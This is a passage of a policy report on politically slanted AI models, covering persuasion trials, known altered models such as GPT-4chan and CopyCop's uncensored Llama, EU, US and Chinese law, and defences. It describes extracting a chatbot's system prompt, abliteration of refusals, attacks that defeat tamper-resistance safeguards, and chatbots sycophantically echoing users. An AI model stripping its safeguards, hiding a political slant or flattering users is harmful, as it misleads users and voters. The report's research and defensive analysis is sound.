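Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these results concern open persuasion.

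### How long do the effects last?

Most of the immediate effect disappears within a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after a similar period.

Changes in feelings toward the other party may also fade quickly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. A week later, those who had discussed Republicans felt only slightly warmer toward them than the others did (0.11 standard deviations).

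These studies followed people after one or two conversations, whereas someone might use a slanted assistant every week. Suppose one conversation a month shifts a person's view by d, and a share r of any earlier shift survives each month. After many months, the shift just after a conversation approaches

d + rd + r²d + ... = d / (1 − r)

With r at 0.4, the total is about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation, so repetition would increase the effect, but only up to a limit. This assumes that every shift keeps fading at the same rate. The total could be larger if part of each shift lasts much longer, or smaller if later conversations persuade less because the person has already heard the arguments.

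*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset on 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves, could help test this.

### From a paid survey to an election

People in these trials talked about politics because researchers paid them to. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations with an AI. In the trial by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants typed nothing in the three minutes they had in 391 of the conversations, even though they were paid.

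A slanted model's effect also depends on who uses it. People who pick an openly conservative or progressive chatbot probably share its slant already, so it is less likely to change their minds, though it might encourage them to vote. An assistant with a hidden slant could reach people with opposing views, but only if they ask it about politics.

Trials have found conflicting results for people who disagree with a model's slant. Lin and colleagues found the largest effects on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party's position. That result contradicted the team's prediction and its pilot study, and the team wants it replicated before treating it as established.

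In a real campaign, people also hear from friends, news outlets and rival campaigns. If both sides use persuasive chatbots with similar reach, much of their effect could cancel out. A chatbot has the best chance of changing the result when the other side has no equivalent, or when nobody responds to it because nobody knows it is slanted.

People do not always act on the opinions they give in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured real petition signatures and donations, and concludes that AI conversations can influence behaviour as well as attitudes. Signing a petition at the end of a chat is still much easier than voting weeks later.

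As an illustration, consider an election with 10 million voters. The votes that a slanted model gains for a candidate are roughly

voters × share reached × effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts

Take an effect of 2 percentage points, close to the US results, and assume that a third of it lasts until election day. The shares reached are invented:

| Scenario | Share of voters reached | Votes gained | Share of all votes |
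|---|---|---|---|
| Openly partisan chatbot | 1% | about 670 | 0.007% |
| Hidden slant in a popular assistant | 20% | about 13,300 | 0.13% |

If all the gained votes came from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by twice as much. An effect of 5 points, which is closer to the Canadian results, would give about 33,000 votes in the second scenario. These figures leave out competing messages and repeated conversations. They are also based on how quickly the effect on people's opinions of candidates fades, and the effect on votes may fade at a different rate.

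A slanted model's influence depends more on how many people use it than on how persuasive it is. Trials suggest that persuasive effects might vary by a factor of about five, while the number of people who discuss an election with a given model could vary by a factor of thousands. An open-weight model edited by one activist starts with almost no users. The same edit to a widely used service, or to a model that many other products build on, could influence far more people.

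### Online political discussion since ChatGPT

Most evidence that doesn't come from surveys is about ordinary chatbots, not deliberately slanted ones. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Left-leaning users' comments became more liberal and right-leaning users' comments more conservative. On average, the change was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But comments also became less toxic, by enough to move a typical comment to about the least toxic fifth.

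The researchers could not see who had used AI, so they estimated it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. The shift toward the extremes occurred mainly among less active users, whose comments also showed the most signs of AI use. Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the political position of the post they answered. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy rather than to more persuasive or extreme writing by the model.

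If that explanation is correct, a model with no political slant can make a discussion more polarised by helping people agree with whatever they are replying to. The study is therefore not evidence that a slanted model would move users toward its own side.

The measure of ideology is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues scored comments by how often they used words and phrases typical of each party's speeches in Congress. AI-assisted comments are longer and may sound more like political speeches, so their scores could become more extreme without any change in the writer's position. ChatGPT also came out just after the 2022 midterm elections, though several tests by the researchers suggest that neither the elections nor a wider trend explains the result. Even so, what people post, especially with a chatbot's help, may differ from what they believe.

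### Extremist attitudes

No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot can draw people toward an extremist movement. The closest evidence is about conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each person named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it.

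The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate claims, and the fourth used four newer models from different developers. The study concludes that models can convince people of conspiracy theories. But its participants started out undecided, and believing a conspiracy theory is a much smaller step than accepting that one's own group must attack another.

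People who already hold extreme views may respond differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political viewpoint. Moderate participants seemed easier to persuade, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This observation comes from reading the conversations, not from a controlled comparison. Strong views also do not always prevent change. In the study of Democrats' feelings about Republicans, the faint effect that remained after a week was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

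Neither study shows what happens when a chatbot agrees with someone's extreme views and encourages them to go further. Seckin and colleagues tested something similar, but only on AI characters. A trial with real people would be hard to justify ethically, because it could succeed only by making some participants more extreme.

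## Who has altered released models for political ends, and which laws reach them?

People have altered language models for political ends since at least 2022, mostly by retraining them or giving them a system prompt. That year, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racist and far-right content. Kilcher's bots used the new model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board within days. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, soon disabled downloads of it.

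In 2023, the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted models to create RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT. He reported that the computing for RightWingGPT cost less than $300. Kilcher and Rozado both announced what they had done, and neither edited the models' activations.

### Removing a slant from DeepSeek R1

In a better-documented case from 2025, Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search engine, set out to remove a political slant from R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had released. R1 avoided many subjects that the Chinese government censors, or gave the official position on them. Perplexity trained the model further and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used some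 40,000 prompts in several languages.

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the new model as unbiased, accurate and factual. The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and other language models to judge how often it dodged a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. That test can show whether the model now answers, but not whether its answers are unbiased. A model that had learned to give only the US government's view of Taiwan would also pass. Perplexity did not disclose the sources of the new answers it trained the model on, so outsiders can't easily check those answers for slant.

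### Chatbots with an advertised slant

Other companies market chatbots on their political slant. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) describes two chatbots made for right-wing users, Enoch and Gab's Arya. Their answers promoted Christian nationalism, described protests as political violence, and played down violence by right-wing groups. The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington* covers "George AI", which the conservative radio host Glenn Beck built as part of a wider push for alternatives to supposedly biased AI. Vice, citing the Australian news site Crikey, reports that conspiracy theorists are also building chatbots.

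News coverage of these products tends to focus on their answers and rarely explains how their makers produced the slant. Arya is a partial exception because, in 2024, users got it to reveal its system prompt, which told it to believe that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. At least some of its slant therefore came from a prompt, which anyone can write without changing a model's weights.

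A model can also fail to show the slant its maker advertises. In the Washington Post's test, Gab's Arya gave purely left-leaning answers more often than Grok or Claude did. Gab may have changed the model or prompt since 2024, or the prompt may affect some subjects much more than others.

### A covert network running its own models

CopyCop, a Russian influence network, hides both its identity and its use of AI. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 websites created that year to the network. Most posed as local news outlets, and others as political parties or fact-checkers. Their targets included the US, France, Germany and Canada. Recorded Future, a security company, judges that John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

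Recorded Future concludes that CopyCop probably writes its articles with "uncensored" copies of a small Llama 3 model on its own servers. An uncensored copy is one modified to refuse fewer requests. The evidence is circumstantial. Dougan showed a French television crew a script that called software for running local models, and a server linked to him had a login page for a self-hosted chatbot. One published article also contained leftover chatbot text with a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to that of the suspected model.

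The pro-Russian slant in CopyCop's text probably comes from its choice of source articles and its instructions for rewriting them, since uncensoring a model does not make it pro-Russian. Dougan also wanted to fine-tune Western models on Russian state news, and told a Moscow round table in January 2025 that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles. Recorded Future does not establish whether CopyCop ever trained such a model.

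Because CopyCop runs its own models, AI companies can't monitor or ban it as they can users of their hosted services. But running its own models seems to lower the quality of its articles. Some went online with the model's comments still attached, including one that described its own tone as objective and factual. Recorded Future suggests that uncensoring can make a model worse at following instructions.

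The network also struggles to find readers for much of this material. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried original CopyCop stories or been mentioned on social media. The stories that spread did so largely through pro-Russian influencers, and many relied on faked videos and documents rather than text from a slanted model.

### Extremist movements

There is little evidence that extremist movements have built working models of their own. The most explicit attempt is a project to create a Nazi-themed model, described in Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026), which summarises a post by the analyst Sarah Womer. The project sought recruits in the US, Germany and Argentina, and planned to add a game and cryptocurrency funding. Small Wars Journal calls it early-stage, gives no evidence of a working model, and doesn't explain how its makers meant to build one.

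GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, found little evidence that terrorist chatbots exist, though it has found growing interest in them. In another analysis, GNET reports that Islamic State supporters on the messaging platform Rocket.Chat discussed using "dark" language models and asked each other for advice. In June 2025, Islamic State's Afghan branch described AI as a morally neutral tool and suggested products for its supporters to use.

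Extremists can also use ordinary hosted services. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) gives the example of videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The article also covers the Anti-Defamation League's test of open-weight models, which did not measure how often extremists use them.

### Positions that developers build in

The original models in these cases were not politically neutral either. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions about China and scored the answers from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, although DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. The Chinese models' lean appeared mainly in answers that endorsed official positions.

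The pro-China lean varied with the model, the language and the prompt. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited extensive documentation. Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced the lean. Some non-Chinese models also occasionally repeated Chinese government narratives.

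The score reflects a political viewpoint. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official narratives, portrayed the government favourably as judged from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sided with government authority. An accurate answer about falling poverty in China might therefore count as pro-China. The scale is better for comparing models than for measuring how far each one is from neutral.

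Some fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaned less toward China than the originals, but Ozerov found that the old lean "can still creep out". This fits evidence from Glass and colleagues that a trained behaviour can return by another route after someone edits it.

Removing refusals is unlikely to remove a political lean, because a model can learn to repeat an official position separately from learning to refuse. Mills (2026) makes this argument in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, using tests by Hirundo. The company sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, so it has a commercial interest in finding such behaviour. In its tests, nearly nine in ten answers from one Qwen model on sensitive geopolitical topics were censored or slanted. However, the article doesn't establish that this model was an uncensored copy, so we can't tell from the figure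 what uncensoring does.

Developers elsewhere face political pressure too. The Russian bank Sber released GigaChat 4, a family of open-weight models, in November 2026. In *Open-Weight-Modelle auf dem Prüfstand*, Stief (2026) expects strict state censorship to affect the models' answers on sensitive subjects. American models also reflect their training text and their developers' policies, and Stief writes that they reflect growing pressure from the US government as well.

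### Has anyone used an activation edit?

No one in these cases is known to have edited a model's activations to give it a political view. The closest technique in common use is abliteration, which makes an uncensored copy of a model by removing the refusal direction from its weights, but it isn't aimed at a particular political view.

An operator could edit a model's activations without anyone outside knowing. The edit can leave the published file unchanged, and an operator who hides a slant has no reason to describe the method. Such edits may be rare, though, because the known cases suggest that a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning already gives most operators what they want, with better-tested tools and less trial and error.

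### Three actors

The law depends much more on what people do with an altered model than on how they alter it. Three kinds of actor have quite different duties:

- **An operator who declares a slant** offers a chatbot or model to others and tells them about its politics, as Gab does.
- **An operator who hides a slant** presents the output as neutral, or as the work of someone else. CopyCop does this with its fake newspapers.
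- **A private user** runs an altered model on their own computer for their own purposes.

A private user who uploads the edited model, or opens it to the public as a chatbot, becomes an operator.

### European Union: who counts as a provider of a model?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that has come into effect in stages, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

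Open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties, but not from the copyright and data-summary duties. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. DeepSeek R1's licence allows this. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and under the guidelines, limits based on the number of users disqualify a licence.

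Someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The guidelines estimate computing for models like Llama with the formula

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

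Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose someone fine-tunes it once on the 190,491 tweets that Tam used, at 50 tokens each, or about 9.5 million tokens in all:

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning once on the tweets | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Reading the tweets once to compute a steering vector | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

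The fine-tuning falls far short of the threshold, which someone would reach only by training on the whole set of tweets more than 500,000 times. If they could not estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² would apply, and they would still need over 70,000 passes through the tweets.

A runtime edit doesn't count toward this calculation because it changes no parameters. For models of this size, the guidelines count only computing that directly contributes to parameter changes. If someone stored the vector in the weights, a regulator might count the computing used to find it, but that amount would be about 1.6 million times smaller than the threshold.

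Larger projects would also fall below the threshold. Tam's research took more than 1,000 hours on one graphics processor. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second, with every operation counted, 1,000 hours would come to 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a sixtieth of the threshold. R1 1776 was probably far below its own threshold too. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, while 40,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would total only 0.4 billion.

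The threshold is deliberately high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning should not make someone a provider, so that developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation. Although the amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable, if rough, guide to whether it has become more capable, it is a poor guide to whether its politics have changed, because changing them takes little data.

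Lowering the threshold would make little difference by itself, because a modifier who becomes a provider mainly has to document the change and the new training data, and none of these duties requires political balance. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even so, a partisan lean would be hard to describe as a significant change in capability.

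The rules are stricter for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B took. Providers of such models must assess and reduce those risks even if the model is open-source. The voluntary code of practice that many of them follow lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks. That could lead an original developer to consider how others might alter its model, but it places no duty on a person who later adds a slant with a small edit.

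### European Union: rules for chatbots and published text

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who offers the public a chatbot under their own name may be the provider of an AI system, even if someone else provides the model inside it. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so being based abroad is not a defence.

Article 50 requires the provider to make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content in a way that software can detect. An operator who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it. This last duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

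According to the law firm Cobalt, these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with guidelines and a voluntary code to help operators comply. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market a grace period to add the machine-readable marks, but that period ended on 2 December.

Article 50 requires operators to disclose the use of AI, but not the AI's political slant. A conservative or progressive chatbot can comply with a notice and the required marks, whether its operator discloses the slant or hides it. But CopyCop's fake newspapers would break the rule on published text if they carried unreviewed AI articles about politics without a label.

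The ban on harmful manipulation comes closer to covering hidden slant. It is one of nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and it has applied since February 2025. It covers deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Concealing a slant might count as deception. Proving the distortion and the harm would be harder, because the trials of persuasive chatbots found average shifts of a few points in support for candidates. The case would be stronger against a large operation shortly before a close election than against a slanted assistant that people occasionally ask about taxes.

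The Act also treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. The European Commission's *Recital 62* justifies this as protecting the right to vote from outside interference. The category excludes tools that only help organise a campaign and whose output voters never see. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and have their systems assessed, but the 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

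Even then, much will depend on the word "intended". A party's chatbot that urges people to vote for the party would plainly qualify. A general assistant with a hidden political lean might not, because its operator can describe it as a tool for answering questions and has a strong reason not to state a political purpose. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy argues that the category is hard to trigger and that the Act's protection of elections is too weak.

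Private users have few duties under the Act. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts people who use AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties the Act places on users, whom it calls deployers. Someone who edits Llama at home and reads its answers therefore has none of these duties. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. A hobbyist who publishes a politically slanted chatbot therefore still has to follow the transparency rules in Article 50.

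### Political advertising and terrorist content in the EU

Two other EU laws apply to the content, whether or not AI wrote it. One is the regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025. It requires a label on political advertisements and information about who paid for them. It also restricts the use of personal data to target people, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. A party that paid to distribute messages from an edited model would have to comply.

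The regulation does not treat opinions that people express in a personal capacity as political advertising, so a private user can post a model's arguments as their own views. If an operator paid to promote a partisan chatbot, the advertisement would need a label. It is less clear whether each of the chatbot's replies would also count as a political advertisement. That may depend on who runs the chatbot and for what purpose, and the regulation was written mainly for ordinary advertisements.

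The 2021 regulation on terrorist content lets national authorities order online hosting services to remove material within an hour. It covers posts that incite terrorism, recruit for terrorist groups or explain how to carry out attacks, but not genuine research, journalism or education. It could cover output from a jihadist or neo-Nazi model once someone posts it. It is less suited to a private chat, which isn't shared with the public, or to a weight file, which produces readable propaganda only when someone runs it.

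National criminal law may apply to the person who posts the material. Germany, for instance, makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way that could disturb the peace. The offence is the same whether a person, an unaltered chatbot or an edited model wrote the words.

### United States: protection for political speech

The US First Amendment strongly protects political speech from government restrictions. A progressive or conservative operator can openly publish a slanted chatbot for the same reason a publisher can run a partisan magazine. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A law that made private chatbots present both sides would probably face a similar challenge.

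Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in a lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's words were speech. An operator who deliberately gives a model a political position has a stronger argument, since the output then reflects a person's choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression.

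Hiding a slant is often legal too. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and false statements are not automatically outside the First Amendment. But several narrower laws could apply to an operator who conceals something:

- **Consumer protection.** A company that sells an assistant as politically neutral after deliberately slanting it may be making a deceptive commercial claim. A regulator would have to show that "neutral" was a specific promise and not just vague praise.
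- **Bot disclosure.** California bans the use of bots to deceive people about their artificial identity in order to influence a vote. An operator can avoid liability by disclosing the bot, without disclosing its politics.
- **Defamation.** A person could sue over a damaging invented quotation, such as those in Tam's steered text. A politician would have to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
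- **Campaign finance.** Paid political advertisements often need to name their sponsor, and foreign nationals may not spend money to influence US elections.

Officials can also use consumer law to press AI companies for chatbot answers they prefer. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in 2025 over their chatbots' answers about President Donald Trump. Bailey treated unfavourable rankings of Trump as possible evidence of deceptive business practices. Such a case would need to distinguish false claims about a product from opinions an official dislikes, because the First Amendment protects those opinions.

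A foreign government's network has less protection, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which works with Dougan, and the EU sanctioned Dougan a year later. Sanctions can freeze their targets' money and discourage companies from providing them with services, and neither government had to prove that anyone had altered a model.

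Private users in the US can edit a model, read anything it generates, and publish most extremist opinions. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Threatening a specific person or giving practical help to a terrorist group can still be a crime.

### United States: federal purchasing and state law

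The federal government has more freedom to set conditions when it buys AI. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models should answer factual questions truthfully, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

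The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideological dogma, and its preamble criticises progressive ideas at length. A speaker in a discussion on the legal site Lawfare said the preamble and the operative rules could have been written by two different people. As written, the rules would also count against a model secretly tuned to favour conservative positions.

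In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts. Agencies should ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model cards, and give users a way to report biased answers. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

A company that hides a partisan edit in a model it sells to a federal agency could therefore breach its contract. Disclosing the slant gives the company a better defence, though the agency can still choose another product. Neither the order nor the guidance regulates what the company sells to the public, or what a private user does at home.

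California's and New York's laws on advanced AI don't cover a partisan edit to a small model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as were used to train Llama 3.1 8B. It mainly addresses catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe risks from the largest developers.

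More than half of US states also regulate deepfakes in elections. These laws mostly cover realistic images, audio or video that show candidates doing or saying things they did not. They seldom apply to ordinary text, so they usually would not cover an essay that misquotes a candidate, even if they would cover a cloned voice reading the same quotation. Some are also vulnerable to legal challenge. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one for violating the First Amendment and the other for conflicting with a federal law that protects online platforms.

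### China: content duties on public services

Chinese law directly regulates the political content of public AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites people to subvert state power, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism or extremism. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

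Disclosure does not protect an operator in China as it might in the US or EU. A chatbot that advocated independence for Taiwan would be illegal even if its operator disclosed that position. An operator who hid the slant would break the same rule, and perhaps the labelling rules as well. A chatbot with a strong slant toward official positions could comply even if users did not know about the slant.

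China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in the mainland. They also let the authorities act against foreign services that reach people there, including by having them blocked. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not directly regulate a private user who edits a model at home. Other laws restrict what that user can post online.

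Rules on public services can still affect models that people download elsewhere. According to Stief, Chinese companies use filters on their official websites to stop or rewrite answers about subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, and train other restrictions into the weights. Someone who runs the model locally avoids only the filters. Outside China, that person generally has no legal duty to preserve the Chinese government's positions, and DeepSeek's licence let Perplexity retrain R1 and publish the result.

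## What could be done, and would it work?

Developers fully control an open-weight model only until they release it. After that, the sites that host an altered copy, the companies that run it and the platforms that carry its text have more influence over it than the original developer does. Most proposed measures need one of these parties to cooperate. The measures tend to work best on operators who declare a slant, less well on operators who hide one, and hardly at all on private users.

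### Weights that resist change

A tamper-resistant model would keep its original behaviour, or stop working properly, if someone altered it. Developers would have to build in this resistance during training, which takes extra computation and can make the model less capable. The protection would be part of the model file, so in principle it could also apply to hidden operators and private users.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to harden models against tampering, mostly to keep them refusing harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such refusals hold up in 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Each model faced nine attacks. Eight retrained the model, on either harmful or harmless data, and one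 altered its internal representations while it ran.

For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings. It kept the most damaging setting that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. A separate score, from 0 to 1, measured how fully and convincingly the altered model complied with harmful requests.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The harmful kinds of retraining averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, while the runtime attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Even retraining on harmless data made models somewhat more compliant. Larger size gave no protection in preliminary tests of one kind of retraining, where Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, both higher than their eight-billion-parameter relatives.

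The hardened models did little better than the others. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unhardened version. The team also applied seven defences of its own choosing to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. However, one carefully tuned defence cut Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, so hardening might stop accidental damage or a low-effort attack.

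Safeguards against retraining can also fail when someone changes the model in another way. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, including one with a safeguard meant to ruin the model if anyone retrains it for harm. Changing prompts or activations instead of retraining substantially increased harmful answers. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple methods involving no training raised the rate of harmful answers from safeguarded models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The mild runtime attack in *TamperBench* was of a different kind, so how well a safeguard works depends on how the model is changed. These results matter for politics because steering works by changing activations.

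None of these studies measured political slant, and it is unclear what a safeguard against slant would protect. Developers can list requests that a model should refuse, such as help with a bomb, but they generally want it to write a campaign speech for either side on request. A safeguard would have to allow such speeches while preventing the model from favoring one side by default, and no one appears to have shown how to do this.

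Tamper resistance would also preserve any slant that the original developer built in. If DeepSeek had made R1 impossible to alter, Perplexity could not have retrained it to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

### Why filtering doesn't work for ideology

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with those documents removed. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering took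 less than 1% as much computing as training.

The protection works partly because the missing knowledge is hard to replace. O'Brien and colleagues note that one research collection of such material, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. By contrast, Tam's collection of tweets by members of Congress is free to download, and anyone who wanted to teach a politically ignorant model about partisanship could start there.

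Removing political knowledge would also leave a model unfit for ordinary work such as summarising a debate, explaining a vote or recognising a misleading slogan, which all require knowledge of what conservatives and progressives believe. That knowledge appears in news, history, court rulings and fiction, so a filter would have to remove much of the training text. The biology filter's makers deliberately set it to remove too much rather than too little, and it removed about one document in twelve to eliminate a single technical subject.

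Filtering training data may also be poorly suited to preventing a political lean. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. They did not test politics, but favouring one side looks more like such a tendency than like a precise fact, such as a step in a laboratory procedure.

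Some extremist material is technical knowledge, such as instructions for an attack, and filtering it out of training data could help. But a movement's doctrine also appears in histories and news reports, so a filter aimed at it would flag some of those by mistake, as language models did with news reports in Nikolaev and Mattheis's search for extremist text. A model that had never seen such material might also be worse at helping moderators recognise it.

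Even where filtering works, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information provided this way, and a model with no knowledge of a movement's ideas could likewise pick them up from a pamphlet.

### Testing how easily a model can be steered

Before release, a developer or outside evaluator could steer a model to the political left and right by equal amounts and measure how far its answers move. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of open models should cover steering as well as retraining. Developers rarely do even the retraining tests. Casper and colleagues could find published pre-release tests of harmful retraining for only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

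Testing a small model would take little computing time. An evaluator who tried two steering directions at five layers and three strengths would have 30 combinations to test. Collecting 400 answers of 300 tokens for each combination would require generating 3.6 million tokens. That would take an hour at 1,000 tokens a second, a modest speed for one high-end graphics processor answering many prompts at once. Scoring the answers and covering enough political subjects would take longer.

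It is less clear what a developer should do with the result. Researchers have steered most of the small models they tried, at least on some questions, so a strict pass mark could block nearly every release. A test could still show that a model moves much further in one direction than the other, or starts inventing quotations when steered. *TamperTest* offers a way to track a model's behaviour throughout retraining instead of only before and after, and evaluators could adapt it to measure how quickly a slant appears.

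Published evaluation results would mainly help auditors, who could compare a suspect chatbot with known signs of steering. They wouldn't stop a hidden operator or private user from steering a model. Publishing the exact layers and strengths that worked best would save those operators and users effort, so evaluators would do better to publish overall results and share the settings only with auditors.

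Developers don't usually call for mandatory testing for political steering. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The models in the political steering studies would probably be exempt because they are far less capable than the ones Anthropic has in mind.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

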